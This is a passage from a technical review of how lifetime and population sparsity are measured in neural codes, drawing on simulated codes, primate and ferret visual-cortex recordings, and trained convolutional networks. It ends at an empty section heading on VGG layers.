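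Papers normally report unweighted averages, which need not obey this rule exactly. In the on/off proof, for example, the unweighted averages agree however much the unit means vary. But the two opposite effects described by the rule recur in simulated codes. Population sparsity tends to rise when units differ more in strength, and lifetime sparsity tends to rise when images differ more in how strongly they drive the whole population.

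### Duplicated and dead units

Equal averages can hide duplicated units, as the first two codes showed. There, a researcher who looked at individual rows would notice that one was full and three were blank. In the next pair of codes, the individual rows don't reveal the duplication either.

| Image | Two pairs of copies | Four different units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
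| 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

Every row and every column in both codes contains two ones and two zeros, so every S is 0.67. The other three measures also give both codes the same values. But in the code on the left, images 1 and 2 share one pattern and images 3 and 4 share another, while in the code on the right every image has its own pattern. To find duplicate patterns, a researcher has to compare the columns, for example by correlating them.

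Adding D dead units to N live ones multiplies every row's a by N/(N + D), so adding as many dead units as live ones halves it.

Suppose 100 units are each on for 20% of the images, at the same strength. The average 1 − a is then 0.80 for both lifetime (columns) and population (rows). Adding 100 dead units raises the population average to 0.90, although the live units respond as before. The lifetime average stays at 0.80 if the researcher leaves out the dead units, whose columns have no score. The two averages match again if the researcher also leaves the dead units out of the rows, or instead counts them as a = 0 in the lifetime average.

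A unit that responds to one image in ten thousand affects nearly every row just as a dead unit does. Unlike a dead unit, it also has a lifetime score, which is very high, so it raises both averages.

### Why independence is not enough

Lehky and colleagues call a system "ergodic", a term from earlier work on the visual cortex, if its lifetime and population responses have identical statistics. They leave open whether a given system is ergodic. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, Berkes, White and Fiser make the stronger claim that the average lifetime and population scores are identical if the units are statistically independent, meaning that knowing the responses of some units doesn't help predict those of the others.

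Lifetime and population scores can differ even when units are independent. In the code with one strong unit, responses never vary, so no unit's response helps to predict another's and the units are trivially independent. Their lifetime S is 0 and their population S is 0.79.

Lifetime and population scores separate in the same way when units' responses do vary across images. Suppose a large population gives independent, exponentially distributed responses, with a mean of 1 for half of the units and 10 for the other half. Every unit has a lifetime S of 0.50, because the score ignores a unit's overall scale. Each row contains responses from both halves, so its mean response is 5.5 and its mean square is 101, which gives an a of 0.30 and an S of 0.70. The population score is higher because the strong half supplies nearly all of the large responses to every image.

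Dividing each unit's responses by its mean brings the population score back to 0.50. Berkes and colleagues did something similar before calculating their population scores, dividing by the standard deviation for a model's responses and by the root mean square for recorded neurons. Their claim is therefore more likely to hold for their own data than in general.

Normalization is only a complete cure if the units' responses have the same distribution apart from scale. Consider a large population of independent on/off units, half on for 10% of images and half on for 50%, all with the same response when they are on. The average lifetime S is 0.70, and so is the average population S, by the on/off proof. Normalization leaves the lifetime scores alone but changes the population score:

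| Each unit's responses divided by | Average lifetime S | Average population S |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Root mean square | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Here normalization creates a gap between the lifetime and population scores, although it removed the gap in the exponential example. Selective units have low means, so dividing by the mean greatly amplifies their rare responses. Researchers who normalize should report the divisor, because the population score depends on it.

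In large populations, lifetime and population sparsity match if units respond independently and all have the same response distribution, as Treves and Rolls assumed in their mathematical model. Real units seldom share one distribution. *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, a simulation study, notes that neurons' lifetime distributions generally differ from each other and from the distributions across the population.

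In a small population, the lifetime and population scores can differ even when the units are identical. Suppose ten independent units are each on in 5% of a long series of time bins, always at the same strength. Their lifetime S is 0.95. No unit is on in 60% of the bins, so those bins have no population score. Berkes and colleagues discarded such bins when they scored recorded populations. Over the remaining bins, 1 − a averages 0.88, which the correction for ten units raises to an S of 0.97. The population score is therefore lower than the lifetime score before this correction and higher after it.

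Equal averages are also not evidence that units are independent. In the code where each unit has its own image, the averages are equal, but the units are strongly dependent because if A is on, the other three must be off.

### Willmore and Tolhurst's comparison

Willmore and Tolhurst tested whether codes with high lifetime sparsity also have high population sparsity, using codes proposed as models of early vision. Each code is a set of filters, and a unit's response to an image is the output of its filter. They measured population sparsity by kurtosis, the Treves-Rolls measure and "activity sparseness", the proportion of units whose response is below a threshold. They also measured the lifetime kurtosis of each unit.

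The three population measures agreed closely, but lifetime kurtosis did not correlate with population sparsity across the codes. Gabor-like codes had rather low population sparsity, although researchers had often assumed it was high because the codes' lifetime kurtosis was high. Principal components had the highest population sparsity.

Principal components score highest, which is surprising because few people would call them a sparse code. The first component is the filter whose responses vary most over a set of images, the second has the largest variance among filters uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In natural images, a few coarse patterns account for most of the variation, so the first components respond far more strongly than the rest. Kellner and Wachtler (2013), in *A distributed code for color in natural scenes*, point out that only a few components are active at any time in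 such a code, but they are always the same ones. The code with one strong unit has the same structure, except that one unit dominates instead of a few.

An idealized example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a very large population gives independent, normally distributed responses with mean zero. In the first version, all responses have the same scale. In the second, a tenth of the units respond ten times as strongly as the rest. In the third, all units have the same scale, but they all respond ten times as strongly to a tenth of the images. S uses absolute values, and activity sparseness counts a unit as active if its absolute response exceeds the standard deviation of the row.

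| | Lifetime kurtosis | Lifetime S | Population kurtosis | Population S | Activity sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scales | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| A tenth of the units stronger | 0 | 0.36 | 22 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| A tenth of the images stronger | 22 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

With unequal units, the population kurtosis is 22, although no unit has a lifetime kurtosis above that of a normal distribution. All three population measures rise together. The agreement Willmore and Tolhurst found therefore makes it unlikely that their ranking is an artifact of one formula, but it cannot show that a high-scoring code uses different units for different images.

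The last row suggests how Gabor-like codes could show the opposite pattern. Patches of natural images differ greatly in contrast. Nearly every filter responds weakly to a patch of clear sky, while many respond strongly to a patch of sunlit leaves. So each filter has many weak responses and a few very strong ones over its lifetime, even if the responses to any one patch are spread fairly evenly across filters. Differences in contrast could produce some of the high lifetime kurtosis without any unit being selective for a particular pattern.

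The ranking of the codes is less certain than the distinction between the two scores, because it can evidently depend on choices made before the scores are computed. A year earlier, Willmore, Watters and Tolhurst, in *A comparison of natural-image-based models of simple-cell coding*, had compared principal components with Olshausen and Field's Gabor-like sparse code. Preprocessing the images, such as taking logarithms of pixel values, strongly affected the results, and principal components with small filters appeared sparser than those with large ones. After controlling for these factors and for differences in the filters' means and variances, they found the Olshausen-Field code somewhat sparser than principal components, though by less than they might have expected.

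Each code contributes only one point to the comparison, so a lack of correlation across a few codes cannot establish that lifetime and population scores are unrelated in general. Later simulations include cases where the scores separate and one where they move together.

Lifetime and population scores separate most clearly in Kellner and Wachtler's color model. They passed natural images through simulated retinal filters and then applied independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Without the retinal stage, the average lifetime kurtosis was 21.4 and the average population kurtosis 4.8. With it, lifetime kurtosis fell to 10.3 and population kurtosis rose to 12.7. Two of the other kinds of preprocessing they tried gave the same lifetime kurtosis, 9.40, but their population kurtosis differed about twofold. It was 10.4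 with a retinal filter whose surround favored the same type of cone (color receptor) as its center, and 4.9 with whitening, which removes correlations between the inputs.

Berkes and colleagues found that the two scores rose and fell together in a sparse coding model, which describes each image patch as a sum of a few elements. Their model had 48 units and learned from small patches of natural images. On 1,800 new patches, lifetime S, population S and activity sparseness all increased as learning progressed. All three fell when the researchers weakened the connections through which the trained units compete to represent a patch. With less competition, several units respond to the same feature, so more units respond to each patch, which lowers population S. Each unit also responds to more patches, which lowers lifetime S. The researchers calculated population S from normalized responses, so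 differences in scale between units cannot explain its changes.

### Dispersal: is the activity shared?

Because a few dominant units can produce high population sparsity, Willmore and Tolhurst's criteria also include dispersal, which measures how equally units contribute. To calculate it, researchers divide the standard deviation of each unit's responses by the largest standard deviation, then either sort the results into a curve or average them. The average is 1 if all units vary equally, and 0.19 in the idealized example where a tenth of the units respond ten times as strongly as the rest.

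When Kellner and Wachtler plotted the sorted curves for their color images, the curve for principal components fell exponentially, while the curve for ICA fell almost in a straight line, so many more of the ICA filters contributed substantially. In their 2000 comparison, Willmore, Watters and Tolhurst also concluded that dispersal was needed to distinguish the Olshausen-Field code clearly from principal components.

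Dispersal depends heavily on the unit with the largest standard deviation. If one unit in a population of 256 has ten times the standard deviation of the others, dispersal drops from 1 to 0.10, even though the other 255 units contribute equally. Dispersal also doesn't measure the strength of constant responses. In the code with one strong unit, every standard deviation is zero, so dispersal is undefined. Normalizing each unit by its standard deviation makes dispersal 1 for any code, so the measure is useful only on responses that keep their original scale.

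Dispersal cannot detect duplicated units either, because identical units have identical standard deviations. Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, ran into this problem with the Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro (BCM) learning rule, which strengthens a unit's connections when its response is above a moving threshold and weakens them when it is below. Under the standard rule, each unit learns alone, so many units end up with nearly the same filter. The researchers trained 256 units on natural images, first with the standard rule and then with a version that divides each response by a signal reflecting the activity of all the units. They ran this normalized version with two settings and added an ICA code for comparison.

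| Code | Lifetime sparsity | Population sparsity | Dispersal | Rank (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BCM | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 99 |
| Normalized BCM, first setting | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 175 |
| Normalized BCM, second setting | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 144 |
| ICA | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 168 |

Rank is roughly the number of filters that are not combinations of the others. (The paper prints dispersal as a sum over units, but values below 1 for 256 units must be averages.)

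The standard BCM code has the highest lifetime sparsity and the highest dispersal of the four, yet its 256 filters have only four distinguishable frequency profiles. Willmore and colleagues attribute its high dispersal to this redundancy. With the first normalized setting, the rank rises from 99 to 175, while population sparsity rises by only 0.02. The ICA code has the highest population sparsity but by far the lowest dispersal, so unequal unit scales may account for part of its score. The experimenters gave all the filters the same standard deviation, but some filters' responses can still vary much more than others', because natural images contain much more of some patterns than of others.

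## Recordings from visual cortex

In a simulated code, the modeler decides whether some units respond more strongly than others. In inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing where neurons respond to objects and faces, neurons differ enough in response strength to make lifetime and population sparsity differ substantially. The most detailed evidence comes from Lehky and colleagues, who measured the responses of 674 neurons to 806 images, then computed lifetime sparsity across images for each neuron and population sparsity across neurons for each image.

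The researchers recorded from two macaques that only had to keep looking at a spot while photographs of isolated objects appeared in quick succession, each for 105 milliseconds. The photographs showed faces, bodies, fish, fruit, trees and man-made objects. Each entry in the matrix is one neuron's mean firing rate over about ten presentations of one image. The researchers included every neuron they could isolate reliably throughout the recording, whether or not it was selective.

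The table gives the median over neurons for lifetime sparsity and the median over images for population sparsity. Besides kurtosis and S, the researchers used an index based on the entropy of the response histogram and another that compares the mean response with the largest response.

| Measure | Lifetime | Population, raw | Population, each neuron divided by its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 1.88 | 9.61 | 7.98 |
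| Treves-Rolls S | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Entropy index | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Mean-to-largest index | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Population sparsity was higher than lifetime sparsity on every measure. It was also higher in each monkey and in each of the three parts of IT cortex that the electrodes reached. Median lifetime kurtosis in the three parts was 2.0, 2.1 and 1.4, and median population kurtosis was 6.9, 9.3 and 4.9, respectively. Researchers have since found the reverse order in some convolutional networks, with lifetime sparsity above population sparsity.

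The lifetime scores are modest. The gamma distribution fit single neurons best of the seven distributions Lehky and colleagues tried, though only by a small margin. Its shape parameter is 1 for an exponential distribution and higher when responses bunch more closely around their mean. The median shape among the recorded neurons was 3.0, which corresponds to an S of 0.25 and an excess kurtosis of 2.0, close to the recorded medians. A unit with exponentially distributed responses would have an S of 0.50 and an excess kurtosis of 6. On average, a neuron's response to its second-best image was 89% of its response to its best image. The researchers took this as evidence against "grandmother cells", neurons that each identify a single object.

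Because the researchers used single electrodes, they had to assemble each row from many separate recordings. Neurons recorded together share some of their random fluctuations, which could change a row's score. In simulations, a correlation of 0.05 between neurons, which the researchers considered reasonable for their conditions, lowered population kurtosis by 1.8%. A correlation of 0.2 lowered it by 6.7%, which is still far too little to explain a fivefold gap.

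An electrode can also miss a neuron that has no spontaneous activity and responds to none of the images shown while the electrode advances. Such neurons would raise population scores, as dead units do in a network, so including them would probably have widened the gap. Lehky and colleagues expected few of them, because the distribution of lifetime scores had a single peak and did not rise again at the selective end.

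### Dynamic range as a cause

A neuron that fires strongly for every image can raise population sparsity by itself, so Lehky and colleagues divided each neuron's responses by its mean and recalculated population sparsity. This removed only about a fifth of the gap in kurtosis but about three quarters of the gap in S.

The researchers relied mainly on kurtosis and concluded that variation in mean rate was not enough to explain the high population scores. Someone who had calculated only S might well have concluded that this variation explained most of the difference.

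The result for S fits the rule that the gap between population and lifetime sparsity depends on the variance of the unit means minus the variance of the image means. The neurons' mean rates varied widely, while the population's average activity changed little from image to image, so the raw population score had to be higher. Dividing each neuron's responses by their mean removes this source of the gap, because every neuron then has the same mean rate. Most of the remaining 0.07 probably comes from differences in selectivity, because selective neurons have the largest mean squares after the division and so count for more in each row than in a median over columns.

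To find the source of the high population kurtosis, Lehky and colleagues removed neurons from the data and recalculated it. They began with 659 neurons and subtracted each one's spontaneous firing rate. Removing the 10% with the highest lifetime kurtosis had little effect on population sparsity, but removing the 10% with the widest dynamic range, measured by the interquartile range of each neuron's responses, reduced it sharply.

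The most selective neurons may matter so little because highly selective neurons tended to have low mean responses (the correlation was −0.52), so even their preferred images would often have produced rates that were unremarkable beside those of other neurons. The test is also somewhat biased toward a large drop for the wide-range neurons, because removing them removes many of the large deviations that kurtosis depends on, which makes that drop less surprising than the small one for the most selective neurons.

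The researchers then kept all the neurons but divided each one's responses by their standard deviation, which gave every neuron the same dynamic range. Population kurtosis fell below lifetime kurtosis, although the neurons still differed in selectivity and mean response. The differences in mean may have helped lower population kurtosis, because they spread out the middle of the distribution of neurons' responses to a single stimulus without adding extreme values.

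Lehky and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a model that gave each of 674 neurons its own gamma distribution, with randomly chosen shape and scale. Population kurtosis exceeded lifetime kurtosis. It stayed high after division by the mean but dropped sharply after division by the standard deviation. When all the model neurons shared one distribution, the two measures were within 2% of each other.

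These tests make dynamic range a convincing explanation for the high population kurtosis in this data set. Lehky and colleagues suggested that biophysics may limit how selective a single neuron can be, and that a diversity of dynamic ranges lets the population become sparser than those limits would otherwise allow. This would help the brain only if different images activated different neurons with wide dynamic ranges.

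### Sample size and choice of images

Lifetime and population kurtosis both rise with sample size, because a small sample often misses the rare, very strong responses that raise kurtosis. Lehky and colleagues drew random subsets of 4 to 800 images for the lifetime score and 4 to 650 neurons for the population score, repeating each draw 10,000 times. The population score rose faster, widening the gap between the two, because strong outliers were more common among different neurons' responses to one image than among one neuron's responses to different images.

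In recordings from V1, population kurtosis can depend heavily on the number of neurons included. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* reports a kurtosis of 2.24 for striped gratings and 3.04 for natural images in a population of 66 neurons recorded together. For populations of ten neurons, each taken from a different session, the values are −0.72 and −0.59. Groups of ten from the same session scored about the same, so recording the neurons separately explains little of the difference. Comparing the published values without checking population sizes might lead a reader to conclude wrongly that one group of neurons had a sparse code and the other did not.

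The choice of images also affects measured sparsity. Lehky and colleagues tested this by adding 100 responses to each neuron's data, drawn from either the most effective or the least effective quarter of its images. Mean lifetime kurtosis was 3.50 for the original set, 2.47 with extra effective images and 3.65 with extra ineffective ones. For population kurtosis, they created 100 new rows of responses by shuffling each neuron's responses among strong or weak images. The mean changed from 12.51 to 12.09 with the strong responses added and to 12.73 with the weak ones.

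The order of the two scores therefore stays the same when the mix of images changes moderately. But the test only reuses responses to the original photographs of isolated objects, so it doesn't show how full scenes would affect the scores. The paper reports normalized population means of about 5.3 for this test, which are hard to reconcile with its normalized median of 7.98, so the raw values are safer to cite.

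A neuron's lifetime score depends on the images, but some neurons are consistently more selective than others. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* compared neurons' scores on a varied reference set with their scores on morph lines, which are series of images that change gradually from one shape into another. With spontaneous activity subtracted, a neuron's scores on different morph lines had an average correlation of 0.56. Its score on the reference set had a correlation of 0.78 with its highest morph-line score.

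### An earlier study that found no gap

Four years before Lehky and colleagues, Franco, Rolls and colleagues (2007) reached the opposite conclusion in *Neuronal selectivity, population sparseness, and ergodicity in the inferior temporal visual cortex*. They also recorded from the IT cortex of macaques doing a fixation task, and found that average lifetime sparseness and average population sparseness were similar. They called the representation weakly ergodic and inferred that the neurons' tuning profiles must be uncorrelated, but equal averages do not establish this, as the simulated codes showed.

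Lehky and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the earlier study's small sample of 44 neurons and 20 images. In their own data, the gap shrank and the uncertainty grew in small samples.

That explanation is plausible, but their resampling test used kurtosis. Franco and colleagues used the activity fraction, which is much less sensitive to sample size. For exponential responses, S averages about 0.48 with 20 images and 0.50 with an unlimited number. A small sample can still miss most of the wide-range neurons that raise population scores, so the number of neurons probably mattered more than the number of images.

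The selection of neurons may also have reduced the gap. Franco and colleagues analyzed only neurons whose responses differed significantly between the 20 stimuli. This excluded neurons whose responses barely vary, which have the smallest dynamic ranges. A population with a narrower spread of dynamic ranges should have a smaller gap.

The studies also found differently shaped response distributions. Franco and colleagues found that 36% of single neurons had exponential firing-rate distributions and that the rates of all the neurons taken together fit an exponential very closely. In the larger study, a log-normal distribution fit the rows better than an exponential, but that comparison excluded rates of zero because the recording window was too short to distinguish a very low rate from none. No one has yet shown which of these differences accounts for the disagreement. The larger study is stronger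 evidence about IT cortex as a whole, but its kurtosis values can't be compared directly with the earlier activity fractions.

### Three assumptions about sparse codes

*Sparse coding in striate and extrastriate visual cortex* (Willmore, Mazer and Gallant, 2011) gives reasons to doubt each of three assumptions common in arguments about the brain: that a code with high lifetime sparsity uses few spikes, that it also has high population sparsity, and that the visual system maximizes lifetime sparsity.

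The assumption about spikes fails because S and kurtosis do not depend on the overall scale of a neuron's responses, so a neuron can have high lifetime sparsity at any average firing rate. Willmore and Tolhurst's simulations had already cast doubt on inferring population sparsity from lifetime sparsity, and Willmore and colleagues again found that the two need not be correlated.

To test the assumption that visual cortex maximizes lifetime sparsity, researchers recorded responses to natural images in macaque areas V1, V2 and V4. These areas are successive stages of visual processing, so if each stage made the code sparser, lifetime sparsity should be highest in V4. Lifetime sparsity did not increase from V1 to V4. Firing rates during a demanding visual task were also higher than theoretical estimates of what the brain's energy supply allows.

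The response distributions in all three areas were close to exponential. Among all distributions of non-negative rates with a given mean, the exponential has the highest entropy, so a neuron whose rates follow it can convey the most information for a fixed average number of spikes (if noise is ignored). Willmore and colleagues suggested that neurons may maximize information under a limit on their mean rate instead of maximizing sparsity. On this view, an efficient neuron should have an S of about 0.50, and a neuron with an S of 0.90 could be wasting some of its capacity.

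### Does experience make visual cortex sparser?

If the visual cortex learns a sparse code, we might expect its activity to become sparser as an animal gains visual experience. Berkes and colleagues tested this in the V1 of 15 ferrets, at ages from eye opening (about 30 days) to adulthood. Each ferret watched scenes from a movie while 16 electrodes recorded its V1 activity in 10-millisecond bins. Lifetime sparsity here means sparsity across time bins instead of images.

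Sparsity fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65 for lifetime S, −0.75 for population S and −0.79 for activity sparseness, the proportion of channels below a threshold. In Berkes and colleagues' sparse coding model, all three had risen during learning. The activity of different channels also became more dependent on each other as age increased, which they thought was the likely cause of the fall in population sparsity.

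They ran a second test with three adult rats, which watched a movie while awake and under four levels of isoflurane anesthesia. Weakening the competition between units had made their model's code less sparse. Isoflurane disrupts connections within the cortex while leaving most of the visual input intact, so it should also have lowered sparsity, but all three scores rose.

Lower firing rates could account for some of this rise, since overall rates fell under anesthesia. In the 25-millisecond bins used for the rats, a channel that fires at random four times a second has a lifetime S of about 0.91. If its rate drops to two spikes a second, its S rises to 0.95, even if it is no more selective. Berkes and colleagues accepted that their measure was sensitive to some changes in firing rate because many arguments for sparse coding concern energy. But this sensitivity makes it harder to tell whether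 the rats' neurons became more selective or just fired less.

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, challenged the prediction about development. Their model, SAILnet, is a network of spiking neurons that inhibit one another and adjust their own firing thresholds to keep their long-term average rates near a target. Zylberberg and DeWeese trained 250 of these neurons on natural images and added up the activity of random groups of eight, to imitate electrodes that each pick up several cells.

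All three scores fell during training when the network started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, and rose when it started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. The two versions ended with very similar sparsity, so the direction of change depended on whether the network started above or below that level. Both versions developed receptive fields like those of real V1 neurons.

Zylberberg and DeWeese also found that sparsity falls during training in Olshausen and Field's original sparse coding model, where each unit adds its own pattern to the reconstructed image. If the patterns start out faint, a unit must respond strongly to contribute much to the image. The model penalizes large responses, so units that would add little to the reconstruction stay nearly off, and the code starts very sparse. As the patterns grow stronger, more units become active.

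This reply shows that falling sparsity in young ferrets does not rule out sparse coding. The reply does not show that ferrets have a sparse code, and it applies to them only if their immature cortex starts out sparser than it ends up. In artificial networks, the change in sparsity between an untrained and a trained layer also depends partly on the initial weights. The anesthesia result is separate because it concerns adult animals, not how sparsity changes during learning.

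### When the same neurons always dominate

A decade after the study of 674 neurons, Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno asked in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* whether high population sparsity in the cortex means that different images activate different neurons. They correlated the population's responses to every pair of stimuli and called the average correlation the pseudosparseness index. The index is 0 if the responses to different stimuli are uncorrelated and 1 if the same neurons respond in the same proportions to every stimulus.

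They illustrated the problem with two model populations that had the same population kurtosis, 1.705. In one, each stimulus activated a different random set of neurons, so the index was 0. In the other, every stimulus produced the same pattern, so the index was 1. No formula that uses only the values in a single row can distinguish these populations.

The researchers then reanalyzed 12 sets of recordings from macaque cortex and found an index of at least 0.59 in all of them.

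| Area | Stimuli | Neurons | Pseudosparseness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, monkey A | Natural images | 66 | 0.78 |
| V1, monkey B | Natural images | 44 | 0.67 |
| MT | Natural video | 45 | 0.62 |
| Anterior IT | Objects | 122 | 0.64 |
| Perirhinal cortex | Objects | 92 | 0.81 |
| Lateral intraparietal area | Shapes | 53 | 0.98 |

The same V1 neurons were also tested with gratings. In monkey A, each neuron's average response to gratings almost perfectly predicted its average response to natural images, with a correlation of 0.987.

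If neurons vary independently, the index is roughly the share of a row's variance that comes from fixed differences between the neurons' mean responses. For anterior IT, the index is 0.64, so about 64% of the variance comes from these differences and about 36% varies with the image. The neurons may still distinguish images, but most of the unevenness in a typical row would be there whatever the animal was looking at, and a population score counts that unevenness as sparsity.

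The index can be 0 even when units differ in dynamic range. This happens in the earlier idealized code where a tenth of the units respond ten times as strongly as the rest, because positive and negative responses cancel across images. Firing rates cannot cancel this way, but responses with the spontaneous rate subtracted can, and so can signed activations in an artificial network.

In a model, Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno found that differences in spontaneous activity between neurons were a key cause of pseudosparseness. But when Lehky and colleagues subtracted each neuron's spontaneous rate in the 2011 study, population kurtosis rose. Differences in spontaneous rate therefore cannot explain the high kurtosis in the earlier IT data, and differences in dynamic range remain the better explanation.

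Imaging can record far more neurons at once. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* used a fluorescent signal that tracks neural activity to record large populations in awake macaques. Only 0.5% of the neurons responded strongly (above half the maximum response) to any given natural image. The responses of these few neurons were still enough to tell the images apart with high accuracy, so the same neurons could not have been responding in the same way to every image.

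The imaging study also reports that population sparseness, measured directly, was comparable to lifetime sparseness. If both measures count responses above the same cutoff, their averages must agree, as in any on/off code. The agreement would then not show whether the underlying graded responses have equal lifetime and population sparsity.

### A continuum of selectivity

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, found a continuum between sparse and non-sparse neurons, which researchers sometimes describe as separate types. They recorded from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while macaques viewed natural images, then trained neural networks to predict each neuron's responses. They kept the neurons whose responses the networks predicted reasonably accurately, 443 in V1 and 205 in V4, and used the networks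 to predict how each would respond to 1.2 million images.

They measured lifetime sparsity by skewness, which is high when a distribution has a long tail of strong responses. Unlike kurtosis, skewness distinguishes a unit that is on for 10% of images (skewness 2.7) from one that is on for 90% (−2.7). The neurons' scores varied continuously in both V1 and V4, and the two distributions were similar, consistent with the earlier finding that lifetime sparsity does not rise from V1 to V4. The researchers used a cutoff of 2.0, the skewness of an exponential distribution, but only for convenience.

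These scores come from predicted responses. They correlated with skewness in the recorded responses at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4. This supports the general pattern but leaves individual scores uncertain. Some of the disagreement is probably due to the small number of test images used for the recorded values, 75 in V1 and 150 in V4. Nearly half of the V4 neurons did not meet the accuracy requirement, although accuracy was only weakly related to skewness.

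Neurons with low skewness tended to have higher baseline firing rates. A higher baseline by itself lowers S but doesn't change skewness, so the relationship must involve the shape of the response distribution. A neuron with a baseline near zero can hardly fire below it, while a neuron with a higher baseline can fire above or below it.

Karantzas and colleagues found that many non-sparse neurons are excited by one visual feature and suppressed by a different one, with graded responses in between. A low lifetime sparsity score therefore does not show that a neuron is unselective, because the neuron may be selective for two features and signal one of them by firing less.

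### Viewing conditions

The same neurons can also have different scores when images are presented differently. Vinje and Gallant, in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, found that individual V1 neurons became more selective when the stimulus also covered the area around the classical receptive field, the region where a stimulus can drive the neuron by itself. Population sparsity also rose, and pairs of neurons became much less correlated. Measurements made with image patches that cover only the receptive field may therefore underestimate how sparse V1 responses are in ordinary viewing.

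According to *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, neurons had higher lifetime sparsity when monkeys moved their eyes over an image than when the image first flashed up. The proportion of neurons that responded significantly also rose. Both can rise together because the proportion counts neurons that responded at all, so it can increase even if each neuron responds to fewer image patches.

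*Neuronal Population Activity in Macaque Visual Cortices Dynamically Changes through Repeated Fixations* (2023) compared first fixations with later ones during free viewing and found lower sparseness in the later ones. In one of the two monkeys, the decrease was significant in every comparison for IT but not for V1 or V2. A cortical sparseness score is therefore a poor fixed target for an artificial network unless the network is tested on comparable images under comparable conditions.

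Parajuli, Franch and Dragoi (*Nature Communications*, 2026) recorded wirelessly from V4 and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and control, while macaques moved freely, without the usual restraints, and inspected their surroundings. Neurons with high sparseness in one area were more strongly coupled to neurons with high sparseness in the other. The very sparse neurons also contributed more to encoding what the animals saw during active wakefulness than passive wakefulness.

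The researchers concluded that sparsification is a general principle of population coding in both areas. They define sparseness as the selective activation of a small subset of neurons, which describes a row of the response matrix, but a "highly sparse neuron" can only be one with a sparse column. Their coupling result relates individual neurons' scores to those neurons' connections, so it does not establish that only a few neurons were active at any one time.

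## Measurements of trained convolutional networks

In macaque IT cortex, population kurtosis was about five times as high as lifetime kurtosis. Two studies from 2016 ran Lehky and colleagues' photographs through convolutional networks and found that lifetime kurtosis was higher than population kurtosis. The networks were trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, into 1,000 categories. They were AlexNet, from 2012, and versions of VGG, a deeper design from 2014, so the results describe an early generation of networks.

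*Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016) compared IT neurons with the last three layers of AlexNet and of VGG-16. These layers are fully connected, so each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer and has no position in the image. Tripp extracted the 806 images from the monkey study's supplementary file, at a lower resolution than the monkeys had seen, and placed them on a larger gray background. He kept the 674 units with the highest peak responses from each layer, to match the number of recorded neurons.

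Lifetime kurtosis exceeded population kurtosis in all six layers. Population kurtosis was similar to that of the IT neurons, but lifetime kurtosis had a longer tail of very high values than in cortex. Tripp found that some units that were active very rarely contributed disproportionately to the sparseness, while the remaining units were less sparse than average.

### How rare units can reverse the order

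A few rarely active units can make lifetime kurtosis higher than population kurtosis. Suppose a very large population uses an on/off code in which 90% of the units are on for 20% of images and 10% are on for only 0.2%. All units turn on independently and at the same strength.

| | Lifetime, mean over units | Lifetime, median over units | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 49.7 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
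| 1 − a | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Each rare unit has a lifetime kurtosis of 495, which raises the mean over units. But hardly any of the rare units are active for a given image, so in that image's row they look like a block of silent units and raise population kurtosis only slightly.

Whether lifetime or population kurtosis is higher depends on how the researcher summarizes lifetime kurtosis across units. Its mean is far above population kurtosis, as in Tripp's networks, while its median is below, as in cortex. When sparsity is measured as 1 − a, the lifetime and population averages are equal, as they must be in any on/off code.

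Both 2016 studies used kurtosis, and one added a measure of the distribution's tail. Neither reported the Treves-Rolls score, so it is unclear whether the networks' order would be the same with a different measure. In cortex, the order was the same on all four measures that Lehky and colleagues tried.

### What choosing units by their peaks does

Tripp's selection rule favors units with high lifetime kurtosis because it keeps those with the highest peak responses, and among otherwise similar units, a higher peak means a higher kurtosis. For example, if a unit's responses to 806 images have a mean and standard deviation of 1, raising the largest response from 7 to 10 would raise the excess kurtosis from 6 to about 11.

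The rule probably also lowers population kurtosis. It discards dead and weakly responding units, which would have added small values to every row, and the remaining units have more similar peak responses. Differences in dynamic range were the best explanation for the high population kurtosis in IT cortex, and the rule removes some of these differences. The monkey study had no such rule, so the close match in population kurtosis between the networks and cortex may be partly due to the selection.

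But selection probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. The two inner layers of each network have 4,096 units each, so Tripp kept about a sixth of them. The output layer has only 1,000, one per category, so he kept about two thirds. Lifetime kurtosis was still higher there. The second study used every unit and found the same order.

### Seven layers of a VGG network

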